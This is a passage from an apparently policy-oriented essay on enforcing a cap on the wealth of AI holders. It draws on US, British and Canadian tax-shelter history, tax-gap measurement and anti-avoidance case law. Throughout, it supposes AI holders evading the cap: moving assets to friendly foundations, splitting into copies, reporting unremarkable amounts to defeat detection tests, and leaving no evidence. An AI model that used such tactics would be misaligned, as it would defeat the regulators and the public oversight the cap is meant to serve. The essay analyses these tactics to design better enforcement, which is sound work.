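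An AI holder that did its own planning would save almost the whole fee. Even with the 40 percent penalty, the authority would have to catch it more than 71 percent of the time for the shelter to lose money on average. Without a penalty, the holder would risk little more than interest. A legislature should therefore be reluctant to let an AI holder escape penalties by relying on an opinion that it, or a copy of it, had written.

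### Whether pressure on advisers ended the wave

The other explanation is that the government made selling shelters too dangerous. The timing fits this better. KPMG disbanded two of the groups behind its shelters in 2002. Rankin reported in *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny* that Ernst & Young had also closed its group by the time of the Senate hearings in November 2003, where three of the four largest firms testified that they had stopped marketing such products. The appeals courts did not rule on the Ervins and the Texas lawyers until years later, after most known buyers had settled.

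KPMG had good reason to settle. Arthur Andersen, another large accounting firm, had closed after its 2002 indictment drove clients away, according to The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution*. A conviction would have barred KPMG from working for public companies, a far greater threat than the $31,000 penalty its staff had weighed against the fee for OPIS in 1998.

Other changes hurt the shelter business. Share prices fell after 2000, which left fewer people with large gains to shelter. In 2003 Congress cut the tax rate on most long-term gains from 20 to 15 percent, which reduced the tax saved by a $10 million loss from $2 million to $1.5 million. It is hard to say how much each change mattered compared with the pressure on firms.

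The pressure on advisers and the economic substance test also depended on each other. The IRS had to find the deals before courts could rule on them, and it found them through the promoters' lists. The test then made it possible for the IRS to win those cases, and buyers would have had little reason to settle if they had expected to win in court.

No one knows how many buyers got away with using the shelters. The $228 million that KPMG paid for expired claims is about ten times what the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found on the 71 late returns, although it also covers shelters outside the Son of BOSS family. Neither figure includes buyers the IRS never identified. The inspector general compared the IRS's list with those of three states and found no state pursuing a buyer unknown to the IRS. This is only mildly reassuring because the agencies had been sharing their lists,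 so a buyer missing from one could easily be missing from all. The count also covers only Son of BOSS. Other shelters may have escaped the list, though some of KPMG's 500 products were probably ordinary tax planning.

Many buyers still failed to meet their tax obligations after the penalties. *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact* (2008), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that 27 percent of those who had settled failed to file or pay on time in the three years after the settlement, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. Both rates were worse than that of taxpayers in general. This suggests that the government stopped the shelters mainly by cutting off the supply.

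### What happens without a human adviser

Cutting off the supply of shelters would be much harder if each AI holder were its own adviser. The IRS investigated 36 promoters and identified about 1,800 buyers, or roughly 50 for each promoter. If every buyer had planned alone, the IRS could not have demanded client lists from promoters and would have needed another way to find each buyer. The mass-marketed shelters were also alike, so learning how one worked helped agents recognise the rest. An AI could design a different structure for every holder at little extra cost.

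The threat of prison or a lost licence would also disappear, as would much of the evidence. KPMG's staff argued about the law in emails that investigators later read, and a worried employee can become an informant. An AI working alone might leave no comparable evidence. Salib and Goldstein propose a duty for AIs to keep logs and cooperate with monitoring, which could partly replace what was lost. If many holders used the same company's model, that company could also keep records of the structures the model designed, much as promoters had to keep lists of buyers, but these records would not cover a holder running its own copy.

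Several of the government's other tools work without an adviser. An authority can demand disclosure from the holder itself, charge it penalties, and keep the time limit from expiring until the holder discloses. Courts can apply the economic substance test to an AI's transaction as readily as to a person's. However, the authority still has to find any holder that does not disclose.

Reports from the banks may be the best substitute for the promoters' lists. The Ervins needed AIG to sell them one option and buy the other, and the Texas lawyers needed a bank willing to pretend to lend them $66.7 million. However well an AI plans, it will often need someone to take the other side of a trade, and the authority can require that party to report the trade. This works only while the other party has more to fear from the authority than to gain from the deal, and it fails if two AI holders can trade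 with each other.

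## Measurement: what tax gaps and threshold studies show about leakage

Counting the buyers of one shelter gives little idea of how much escapes a whole tax system. Tax authorities estimate that with the tax gap, the difference between the tax they believe is legally due and the tax they collect. The gap is a good measure of cheating and carelessness, but it mostly leaves out legal avoidance, the kind of leak that matters for a cap on AI wealth. Economists have found other ways to measure some of what it misses.

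### How to estimate unpaid tax

The IRS estimates part of the unpaid tax by auditing a random sample of returns and scaling up the result (GAO, *Tax Gap*, 2024). It needs a random sample because auditors usually pick returns that look suspicious, so their ordinary findings don't represent all returns. If 1,000 random audits found $600,000 of unpaid tax, or $600 per return, the estimate for 150 million returns would be $90 billion.

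Auditors also miss some unreported income, so the IRS estimates how much its most thorough auditors would have found if they had examined every return. These auditors find about three times as much unreported income as the average auditor, according to *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (Reck, Risch and Zucman, 2021). In the paper's invented example, one auditor in ten finds all the unreported income and the other nine find a fifth of it. Together they find 28 percent, so the IRS would multiply their findings by about 3.6. In the real estimates, this correction accounts for between half and two thirds of the tax thought to be lost to underreporting by individuals. The correction leaves out anything that even the best auditors miss, and if the toughest auditors are merely overzealous, it adds tax that nobody owes.

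The other approach works from the top down. Suppose national statistics show that households spent £12 billion in restaurants, including value added tax (VAT) at 20 percent. The restaurants owe £2 billion of that in VAT. If they paid £1.8 billion, the gap is £200 million, or 10 percent of the tax due. HMRC's *Second estimate of the VAT gap* describes how Britain uses roughly this method. The calculation relies mostly on official consumer spending data, and uses the national accounts for spending by government, charities and some businesses. The resulting estimate can include tax lost on cash sales that no auditor would find, but it does not identify who failed to pay or why.

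### The American and British figures

The newest American tax gap figures are projections for 2022. The IRS (2024) estimated that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time, about 15 percent of what they owed. It expected to collect $90 billion of that eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. To make these projections, the IRS applied compliance rates from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns to the larger economy of 2022. An update for 2023 was due in autumn 2025 but had not appeared by 20 September 2026, when Bell (2026) reported the delay in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*.

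Taxpayers report income more accurately when someone else also reports it to the IRS. Employers report wages and withhold tax from them, and employees report 99 percent of those wages correctly. Where the IRS gets little or no information from anyone else, as with much farm, rental and small-business income, people misreport about 55 percent, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Landlords are unlikely to be so much less honest than nurses, but a nurse who left out her salary would get a letter from the IRS because her employer had already reported it.

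Britain's gap is smaller. *Tax gaps* (2026), from the British tax authority HMRC, puts it at £59.2 billion for the 2024–25 tax year, or 6.4 percent of all tax due. Small businesses account for 62 percent of it and wealthy individuals for 6 percent. HMRC also divides the gap by behaviour. The shares below come from HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) and two accountancy bodies' summaries, ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) and BGM's *Latest tax gap sets another record*.

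| Behaviour | Share of the British gap | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable care | 35% | £20.7 billion |
| Evasion, criminal attacks and the hidden economy | 26% | £15.4 billion |
| Error | 16% | £9.5 billion |
| Disputed legal interpretation and non-payment (the remainder) | 22% | £13.0 billion |
| Avoidance | 1% | £0.6 billion |

On these figures, avoidance costs Britain about 6 pence for every £100 of tax due. This estimate is not very reliable. HMRC estimates the part that comes from marketed schemes using what it has called an experimental method, and its *Tax gaps* (2025) notes that a change of method in the previous edition had already reduced avoidance's share. HMRC also revises the whole series heavily. It first put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8 percent, then at 5.7 percent, and now at 6.6 percent, a total revision nearly thirty times as large as the avoidance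 estimate.

### A structure that works does not appear in the gap

The main problem is that a tax gap counts only tax that is legally due, which a better method would not change. The Benenson family moved more than $5 million into two Roth accounts, but this adds nothing to the US tax gap because the courts upheld the arrangement. The workaround for the limit on deducting state taxes costs the federal government about $20 billion a year, and it also adds nothing to the gap because the IRS accepts it.

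HMRC's avoidance category comes closer to covering such arrangements, because HMRC defines avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage Parliament never intended, within the letter of the law but not its spirit. But HMRC decides what Parliament intended, and according to its annual report, most avoidance schemes it encounters fail to deliver the savings their promoters promise. So the 1 percent consists largely of avoidance that doesn't work. The figure excludes planning that HMRC regards as legitimate or has challenged unsuccessfully in court, however much revenue is lost.

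The measured gap can therefore rise while leakage falls. Suppose 1,000 AI holders have each lawfully placed $3 million in friendly foundations to stay under the example cap. The measured gap is zero, although $3 billion has leaked. If the legislature then closes the loophole, and 900 holders bring their money back while 100 hide it, the measured gap rises to $300 million. Official statistics would show compliance getting worse even though leakage had fallen by 90 percent.

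Most of the tax gap comes from ordinary failures to file, report or pay, so treating the whole gap as the work of clever planners is the opposite mistake. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, which tests AI systems on tax strategies, open by saying that "tax-minimization schemes" cost the American government over $600 billion a year, citing the IRS. That figure is the net tax gap. Of the $696 billion gross gap, $94 billion is tax that people reported correctly but did not pay on time, and $63 billion is tax owed by people who did not file on time. The other $539 billion is underreporting, and most of that is ordinary too. In random audits, about half of the unreported income that auditors detect belongs to sole proprietors, such as a plumber who leaves out his cash jobs.

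Even deliberate fraud comes to much less than $600 billion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates it at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, including tax lost in the shadow economy, which tax gaps cover poorly. Nobody has a good figure for how much tax is lost to schemes. The $539 billion includes schemes that fail in law, but doesn't separate them from unreported cash work, and it excludes schemes that succeed.

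### What auditors miss at the top

The gap also misses some tax that is legally due, particularly from the very rich. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied 105,167 random audits of American tax returns from 2006 to 2013. Before any correction for what auditors overlook, the audits showed that people across most of the income scale had failed to report 4 to 5 percent of their income, compared with 0.6 percent among the top 0.01 percent. Unless the richest Americans were by far the most honest, this suggests that auditors were missing income they hid.

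Guyton and colleagues tested this by comparing the random audits with ordinary ones, in which the IRS picks its targets. Ordinary audits reached about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year, and auditors recommended that those taxpayers pay an extra $967 million a year. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2 percent of the tax the whole group owed. The random audits implied a total of less than 0.05 percent, which is less than a twentieth of what auditors recommended for only part of the group, so the random audits must have missed a great deal.

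Random IRS audits missed offshore accounts almost completely. When the IRS began a crackdown on foreign banks in 2008, tens of thousands of Americans came forward. The IRS had already randomly audited 187 of the people who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011. The auditors had noticed a problem with foreign accounts in fewer than five of those cases. The detection rate is very low, even though the sample is small and anyone caught in an earlier audit would have had less reason to come forward later.

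Individual audits also missed income from private businesses, because an auditor examining the owner rarely checked the business's books. The highest earners receive about 45 percent of their reported income through partnerships and corporations taxed like partnerships. The individual audits found less than 5 percent of this income unreported. When the IRS directly audited 4,515 such corporations for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had left nearly 20 percent of their true profits unreported.

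Adding estimates for both kinds of evasion raises total unreported income by 11 to 29 percent but changes its distribution much more. In the raw audits, the top 1 percent of earners account for 11.4 percent of unreported income. The additions raise that share to between 20 and 44 percent.

That range is wide because nobody observes most of the evasion. An earlier version of the study, Guyton and colleagues (2021), gave a single headline figure, a 50 percent increase in the top 1 percent's unreported income. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists who had worked on tax data in the US government, argued that the method was biased upwards. They said that a taxpayer with a lot of detected evasion has probably already had a thorough audit, so multiplying the detected amount by three or more counts income that does not exist. They proposed multipliers from 8 for people with little detected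 evasion down to 1 for those with the most.

Reck and colleagues replied that the error can go in either direction, because a tax evader who had a lax auditor gets too small a multiplier. They called Auten and Splinter's multipliers ad hoc. But applying those multipliers to the audit data lowered their estimate of evasion within the top 1 percent, and they accepted that their own method might overstate evasion at the very top. Auten and Splinter did not dispute that random audits miss offshore accounts and business income.

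In a note that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter later cited older research that attributed only 5 percent of underreporting to the top 1 percent. The research ranks people by the income they reported. That ranking suits his criticism of a rival inequality series, which also assigns hidden income by reported income, but it is a poor guide to how much the rich evade. Someone who earns $2 million and reports $200,000 drops out of the top 1 percent, and the missing $1.8 million is counted as evasion by someone with a lower income. The evidence that audits miss a lot of underreporting at the top is strong, but the amount remains uncertain.

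Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which concealment has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for people with a lot of tax to evade. Cheap AI planning would lower that cost.

### Profits shifted by multinationals

None of this measures planning that auditors accept. To measure it, a researcher has to compare what companies report with what they would probably have reported if tax did not matter. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman made this comparison for multinational companies in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023).

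Multinationals shift profit mainly through payments between their own subsidiaries. Suppose a coffee chain earns $100 million in Germany. It places its brand in an Irish subsidiary, which charges the German one $80 million a year to use the brand. Germany then taxes $20 million, and Ireland taxes $80 million at a lower rate, although the chain sells the same coffee in the same shops. German officials can dispute the fee, but no other company pays to use the brand, so there is no market price to compare it with. An AI holder's translation program would be hard to value for the same reason.

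Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman compared how much profit foreign-owned and local companies make per dollar of wages. In most countries, foreign-owned companies make slightly less than local ones. In tax havens they make many times more, and in Ireland they made about $8 per dollar of wages in 2015. Treating the excess as shifted profit, the three economists estimated that multinationals moved to havens 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries that year.

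Wages are a rough yardstick, because a drug company with one valuable patent and few employees would look like a profit shifter wherever it was. The accountants Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have also argued that some of the American data behind such estimates count the same income more than once when one subsidiary owns another, and that the true amounts are considerably smaller.

The trend may be more reliable than the level if the errors stay similar from year to year. Wier and Zucman extended the series and found that the share stayed roughly constant, at about 37 percent, from 2015 to 2019. Governments had agreed a large package of measures against profit shifting in 2015. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group that Zucman directs, later put the amount for 2022 at about $1 trillion, or 35 percent. The share might have risen without the measures, but it did not clearly fall in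 the seven years after governments agreed them. For comparison with the $1 trillion, the IRS estimates the entire American corporate tax gap at $50 billion.

### Firms that stay just below a line

Researchers can also look for leakage at a threshold. If a law applies only to companies that reach a certain size, and companies don't respond to it, there should be about as many just below the threshold as just above it. A cluster just below the threshold means some companies are responding.

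The economist Kazuki Onji found such a cluster in Japan, which introduced a VAT of 3 percent in 1989. Companies with sales of up to 500 million yen could use a simplified method, which assumed for most trades except wholesaling that the value a company added was 20 percent of its sales. A company with sales of 900 million yen whose value added was actually 40 percent of sales would owe 10.8 million yen under the ordinary method. If it split into two companies with sales of 450 million yen each, they would owe a total of 5.4 million yen under the simplified method.

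In *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds* (2009), Onji compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax took effect. Afterwards, a cluster appeared just below 500 million yen, and he concluded that larger companies had separately incorporated parts of their business to pass as several small ones. Japan later lowered the limit in stages, to 50 million yen by 2004. The company in the example would then have had to split into at least 18 companies, each with its own accounts, which few owners would think worth the trouble. An AI holder that could copy itself and file its own paperwork could run 18 companies almost as easily as two.

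French companies respond to a headcount threshold. At 50 employees, a firm takes on duties that include profit-sharing and a formal plan for large redundancies. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied company records from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). About 400 manufacturers had 49 employees, but only about 160 had 50. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour and that the loss to France was 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly because wages could not fall enough to offset the cost to firms. With fully flexible wages, the estimated loss was 1.3 percent.

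That conclusion depends on firms that report 49 employees actually having 49. The data came from tax returns, on which firms state their own headcount. Researchers at France's statistical office compared the tax returns with payroll data, and Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu later examined the accuracy of the reported headcounts in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Policy Thresholds* (2022). The drop at 50 is much weaker in the payroll data. Many of the firms clustered just below 50 employees had apparently grown past that number without reporting it. The economic damage may therefore be smaller than Garicano and colleagues estimated, and the amount of misreporting larger.

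Together, the Japanese and French studies show that a firm facing a size threshold may really stop growing, divide itself on paper, or misreport its size. These responses look identical in a chart of company sizes, but a legislature that imposed a cap would want only the first.

### Measuring leaks from a cap on AI wealth

An authority enforcing the example cap could run the same test. If 400 AI holders reported net assets between $9.9 million and $10 million, and very few reported between $9.8 million and $9.9 million, that would suggest some were avoiding the cap. The test works on French manufacturers because they aim for 49 employees and don't try to hide it. A planner that expected this test could report $6.3 million and tell its copies to report other unremarkable amounts. A smooth distribution would then be weak evidence that nobody was avoiding the cap.

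Third-party reporting would help more. The figures for wages suggest that simple concealment would become rare if banks, exchanges and data centres had to report what each AI held with them. But a bank reports an account's legal owner, so if an AI moved $3 million to a friendly foundation, the bank would correctly report the foundation as the owner.

Finding that money requires a measure that, like the comparison of profits with wages, does not depend on who owns what. An AI that declares $9 million in assets while its instances use $50 million of computing a year deserves a closer look. A customer may be paying for the computing, just as the drug company may have a valuable patent, so officials could use the ratio only to decide where to start looking.

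The compliance rate could also be high even if a very large amount of wealth escaped a cap. Most of the British tax gap comes from small businesses, and ICAEW reports that HMRC thinks 55 percent of small companies may be filing incorrect returns. Illegal leakage is therefore widespread, and much of it is careless. But lawful leakage and the evasion that is hardest to detect are concentrated among the owners who can afford the best advice. If 990 out of 1,000 AI holders stayed under a $10 million cap and the other ten each controlled $1 billion through structures, $9.9 billion would have escaped the limit, yet the compliance rate would be 99 percent, or officially 100 percent if the structures were lawful.

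## Court decisions: how general anti-avoidance rules and purpose tests have performed

Tax gaps exclude any structure that the courts have upheld, so how much wealth escapes a cap depends partly on what judges will accept. Judges have disagreed about this since 1935, when the highest courts of the United States and Britain took nearly opposite views of two tax plans within a few months of each other.

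### Gregory, Westminster and Ramsay

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held about $133,000 in shares of another business, and she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed income tax on their full value as a dividend. But American law let a company move assets into a new one tax-free as part of a "reorganization". In September 1928 she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She received the shares as proceeds of its liquidation, which meant a lower tax rate on a profit of only about $76,000.

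In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court ruled against a taxpayer even though each step she took fitted the words of the statute. The Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means. But the company she had created did no business and existed only to pass shares to her, and the justices did not think Congress had meant that by a "reorganization".

The Duke of Westminster's plan was simpler. He could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct yearly sums he was bound by deed to pay. He signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff regular payments for seven years, whether or not they kept working for him, on the understanding that these would replace most of their wages. Four of the five law lords ruled for the Duke because the deeds really created the obligations they described. Lord Tomlin wrote that every man is entitled,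 if he can, "to order his affairs" so that he owes less tax.

The two courts would have applied different tests to the AI holder that gave $3 million to a friendly foundation on 30 December. The American court would have asked whether the foundation did anything except pay the AI's computing bills, while the British court would have asked only whether the foundation really owned the money.

Britain moved towards the American view in 1981. W. T. Ramsay, a farming company with a taxable gain, had bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. Ramsay acquired a company and made it two equal loans at 11 percent interest, with the right to raise one rate if it lowered the other. It raised one rate to 22 percent and cut the other to zero. The first loan became much more valuable, and the borrowing company lost a similar amount of value. Ramsay sold the valuable loan for a gain that it believed was exempt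 from tax, and claimed the loss on the company's shares. The law lords looked at the series of transactions as a whole and found that the scheme had produced neither a gain nor a loss.

Later British judges treated *Ramsay* as a way of reading statutes. A court works out what kind of transaction Parliament had in mind, then asks whether the arrangement as a whole is of that kind. This approach helps less when Parliament has chosen a fixed test, such as a date or a percentage, because the arrangement may really meet it. Parliament added a general anti-avoidance rule in 2013.

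### Four modern tests

Section 7701(o) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 2010, applies the reasoning in *Gregory* as a two-part test. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose apart from that tax. A taxpayer who points to a possible profit must show that it was substantial compared with the tax saved, so a $140,000 profit would not justify a $3 million tax saving.

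A taxpayer who fails the American test owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the return did not disclose the transaction. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) explains that this penalty applies regardless of the taxpayer's intentions. The two Texas lawyers who bought the BLIPS shelter escaped penalties because they had relied on their advisers in good faith. Such reliance would not have protected them under the 2010 law, and an AI holder could not protect itself by writing its own legal opinion.

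Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which dates from 1988, has three steps. A court first asks whether the taxpayer got a tax benefit. It then asks whether at least one transaction in the series was an "avoidance transaction", which originally meant one not carried out primarily for a purpose other than the tax benefit. Finally, it asks whether the result abused the provisions the taxpayer relied on. The taxpayer must disprove the first two points, but the government must prove clear abuse.

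The British rule applies only if it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Even then, the arrangement is abusive only if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still uphold it if other sensible people could think it reasonable. The tax authority must normally put a new type of arrangement to an independent advisory panel. Courts must take the panel's opinion into account but are not bound by it. The penalty is 60 percent of the tax.

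The fourth test, the principal purpose test, applies to tax treaties. It denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The taxpayer can keep the benefit by showing that granting it would fit the treaty's object. Suppose a business moves to Luxembourg mainly to be near its customers, but also to pay less tax under a treaty. The move would have passed the second step of Canada's original test. Under the principal purpose test, the business would probably have to show that the treaty was meant for companies like it.

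### Deans Knight: the benefits of control without legal control

Canadian companies can carry a loss forward for up to 20 years and deduct it from later profits. To stop people buying failed companies for their losses, section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act cancels old business losses when someone acquires control of the company, unless the company carries on the same or a similar business. Control means owning enough shares to elect most of the board, so the rule, much like the example cap, depends on a fixed fact.

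The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) describes how one company got around this rule. Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research business, had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. In 2007 its finance chief told the board that the company could sell them for 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar. By November it had six months of cash left.

In 2008 Forbes moved its business and debts into a new parent company. This left Forbes an empty shell with $90 million of deductions. A venture capital firm, Matco, lent the shell about $3 million in return for the right to convert the loan into 35 percent of the votes and 79 percent of the shares. The parent kept the other 65 percent of the votes, so on paper it was still in control. Matco guaranteed the parent at least $800,000 for its remaining shares, even if it never sold them.

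A contract gave Matco most of what a controlling owner would have had. The shell could not pay a dividend, issue shares or sign a contract without Matco's consent, and it could only consider new business that Matco found for it. If it refused that business, its parent lost the guarantee. Under Canadian law, an agreement that all the shareholders sign can amount to legal control. Matco's managing director therefore had a separate holding company buy 100 shares and not sign the contract.

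Matco then found a fund manager that wanted to buy cheap corporate debt after the 2008 financial crisis. In March 2009 the shell, now called Deans Knight, raised more than $100 million from investors to do this. Over four years it deducted nearly $65 million of Forbes's old losses and credits from its profits. At an assumed tax rate of 25 percent, those deductions would have saved about $16 million in tax, for which Matco had agreed to pay $3.8 million.

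Everyone accepted that control had not changed in the legal sense and that the deal was a tax avoidance transaction. The only question was whether it was abusive. The Tax Court held that it was not, but the Federal Court of Appeal disagreed, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court sided with the appeal court by seven to one (Supreme Court, *Case in Brief*, 2023).

Justice Rowe, writing for the majority, separated the reason for the rule from the means Parliament chose. Parliament wanted to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses against the profits of a different business. It measured control by votes because votes are easy to count and a looser test would have caught many harmless deals. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and Matco had what Rowe called the "functional equivalent" of control. The deal had therefore produced the result Parliament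 was trying to prevent.

Rowe added that votes would remain the test in ordinary cases. A company that changes its contracts for business reasons can still rely on the fixed rule, because the GAAR applies only to tax-driven arrangements. Weisbach recommended something close to this combination of a fixed rule and a standard that backs it up.

### The dissent

Justice Côté thought the majority had replaced Parliament's rule with its own. Elsewhere in the same Act, Parliament uses a broader test of control that counts influence as well as votes, but it left that test out of section 111(5). Côté argued that when a legislature keeps a highly foreseeable gap open, it probably means to, so using the gap should not count as abuse. She also thought a contract differs from voting power, because a company that breaks a contract may owe damages but can still act. The trial judge, who had heard the witnesses,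 found that Deans Knight was free to refuse Matco's proposal.

Rowe has the better argument about purpose. If the words of a fixed rule always expressed its whole purpose, a GAAR could never apply to fixed rules, which are the ones planners most often get around. But Côté was right that Rowe's approach leaves the boundary unclear. Rowe wrote that some deals short of legal control would not be abusive, but he didn't say which of Matco's rights made this one abusive. A planner could drop the veto on dividends, or let the company choose among three new businesses, and nobody could be sure when the deal became acceptable. An AI could draft hundreds of such versions and choose the one that gave up the least.

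Parliament also added a specific rule in 2013. It treats control of a company as changing when someone holds shares worth more than 75 percent of the company without controlling it, if avoiding the loss rule was a main reason for the arrangement. Matco's 79 percent would probably have exceeded that threshold, but a planner can stop at 75 percent. The rule also came too late to cover the 2008 deal, to which the GAAR did apply.

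The government had given much the same reasons for wanting a general rule in its 1987 White Paper. It said that specific rules sometimes create new loopholes and do not reach deals completed before they take effect. These are the problems of k and T in the gaps-and-patches model.

### Alta Energy and PepsiCo

Two years before *Deans Knight*, the same court had allowed a plan that looked at least as artificial. An American oil and gas company put a Luxembourg company between itself and its Canadian subsidiary, as the Supreme Court's *Case in Brief* (2021) explains. The Luxembourg company later sold the subsidiary at a gain of more than $380 million and claimed that a treaty exempted it from Canadian tax. The treaty let Canada tax gains from selling companies whose value came mainly from Canadian land and resources, unless the company used that property for its own business.

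RSM Canada's *Alta Energy* sets out the government's argument that a company with no real economic connection to Luxembourg was abusing the treaty. Six of nine judges disagreed. They found that Canada wanted foreign investment and knew that investors would come through Luxembourg, a well-known tax haven. Canada had accepted the loss of revenue when it agreed to the exemption, so using the exemption did not defeat its purpose.

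Côté wrote the majority opinion in *Alta Energy*, and Rowe co-wrote the dissent. In *Deans Knight*, Rowe wrote the majority opinion and Côté dissented. Only two judges were in the majority both times. The cases are consistent if Canada chose to leave one gap open and not the other, but whether it did is a difficult historical judgment. The American appeals court in *Summa Holdings* made a similar judgment when it let the Benenson family keep their tax savings. An AI looking for a way around a cap could therefore search the legislative record for gaps that lawmakers had noticed and left open.

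The Australian case raised a different problem. Schweppes Australia bottled Pepsi and Gatorade under agreements with two American companies in the PepsiCo group, and paid for the concentrate it used. The agreements also let Schweppes use the brands at no separate charge. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the tax commissioner argued that part of the price was really a royalty, on which the American companies owed tax. Alternatively, he argued, they owed a diverted profits tax, an anti-avoidance tax on multinationals.

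In August 2025 the High Court ruled for PepsiCo by four to three. To apply the diverted profits tax, the court had to compare what happened with what would reasonably have happened without the scheme. Pasialis and Wang (2025), in *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax*, report that the commissioner's claim failed because he had no reasonable alternative to compare with. The majority regarded the payments as the price of concentrate and did not accept that the parties would otherwise have agreed to a royalty. The three dissenting judges thought the payments included a royalty.

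An anti-avoidance rule often requires a comparison with what the taxpayer would have done otherwise, because the advantage cannot be measured without one. The more unusual a deal is, the harder this comparison becomes. An AI holder may have no similar competitors and no long record of ordinary behaviour to serve as a baseline.

### The Canadian record and the 2024 amendments

The Supreme Court of Canada decided six GAAR disputes between 2005 and 2023. The government won four of them.

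| Case | What the taxpayer did | Main deal | Judgment | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Canada Trustco* | A bank bought trailers and leased them back to claim depreciation | 1996 | 2005 | Taxpayer, unanimous |
| *Mathew* | Investors used a partnership to obtain a failed lender's losses | 1993 | 2005 | Government, unanimous |
| *Lipson* | A couple rearranged loans to make the interest on a home purchase deductible | 1994 | 2009 | Government, 4–3 |
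| *Copthorne* | A corporate group kept a tax-free capital balance that a normal merger would have cancelled | 1994 | 2011 | Government, unanimous |
| *Alta Energy* | An American group held its Canadian company through Luxembourg | 2012 | 2021 | Taxpayer, 6–3 |
| *Deans Knight* | A company sold the use of its losses without changing legal control | 2008 | 2023 | Government, 7–1 |

Six cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the delays are more informative. The final judgment came 9 to 17 years after the deal, with an average of about 13. An AI holder that doubled its wealth every year would be more than 8,000 times richer after 13 years, so a court order to give back the original excess would hardly matter. A legislature would need power to freeze disputed assets or to take the growth as well.

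In 2024 Parliament strengthened the GAAR. A transaction now counts as avoidance if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes, whereas previously it had to be the primary purpose. A significant lack of economic substance now tends to show abuse but does not prove it. The government has three more years to reassess a transaction that the taxpayer did not disclose. A new penalty equals 25 percent of the tax benefit, but taxpayers can avoid it by disclosing the transaction.

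The penalty only moderately reduces the expected gain from a shelter. For an AI holder that pays no adviser, a shelter subject to a 40 percent penalty loses money on average only if the chance of being caught and defeated is above 71 percent. The threshold is 80 percent with Canada's 25 percent penalty and about 63 percent with Britain's 60 percent penalty.

### When the American test applies

Section 7701(o) applies only to transactions for which the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", and Congress did not define that word. People make many ordinary choices only to save tax, such as putting money into a retirement account instead of a normal one, and few would want a court to disallow the tax benefit. American judges now disagree about how to exclude such choices from the test.

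In *Patel v. Commissioner*, decided in November 2025, a couple had deducted premiums paid to small insurance companies they controlled. The Tax Court held unanimously that judges must decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant before they apply its two-part test. It then found that the doctrine was relevant and that the arrangement failed the test. The couple also owed the 40 percent penalty, because disclosure counts only if it comes with the tax return, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025). The blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) describes another insurance dispute, *Royalty Management*, in which the Tax Court has since had to take *Patel* into account.

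The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader view in April 2026. In 2017 Congress let American companies deduct dividends received from foreign subsidiaries and paired this with a new tax on the subsidiaries' profits. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the two provisions started on different dates, and Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, used the gap between them. An internal restructuring called Project Soy created $2.4 billion of foreign earnings, and the company claimed the dividend deduction on them (Covington, 2026).

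Liberty Global argued that it had followed the statute exactly. The court ruled two to one that this was no defence, relying partly on *Gregory*, according to PwC. It held that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the code "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress" (quoted by Proskauer). The company lost the deduction and owed the 40 percent penalty.

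Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit (4/30/26)* (2026) welcomed the result. Davis Polk's lawyers thought the opinion gave no meaningful guidance. NTUF, a taxpayers' group that filed a brief in the case, would prefer judges to use the doctrine only when it is clearly needed. The critics have a point, because the court's test depends on what Congress intended. Canadian judges were divided over much the same question, but an American taxpayer who gets it wrong pays a strict penalty.

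The gap in this case came from two dates. A cap would also have dates, such as its effective date and the date for counting assets, and a planner could look for other provisions that started or stopped at different times.

### A purpose test for the example cap

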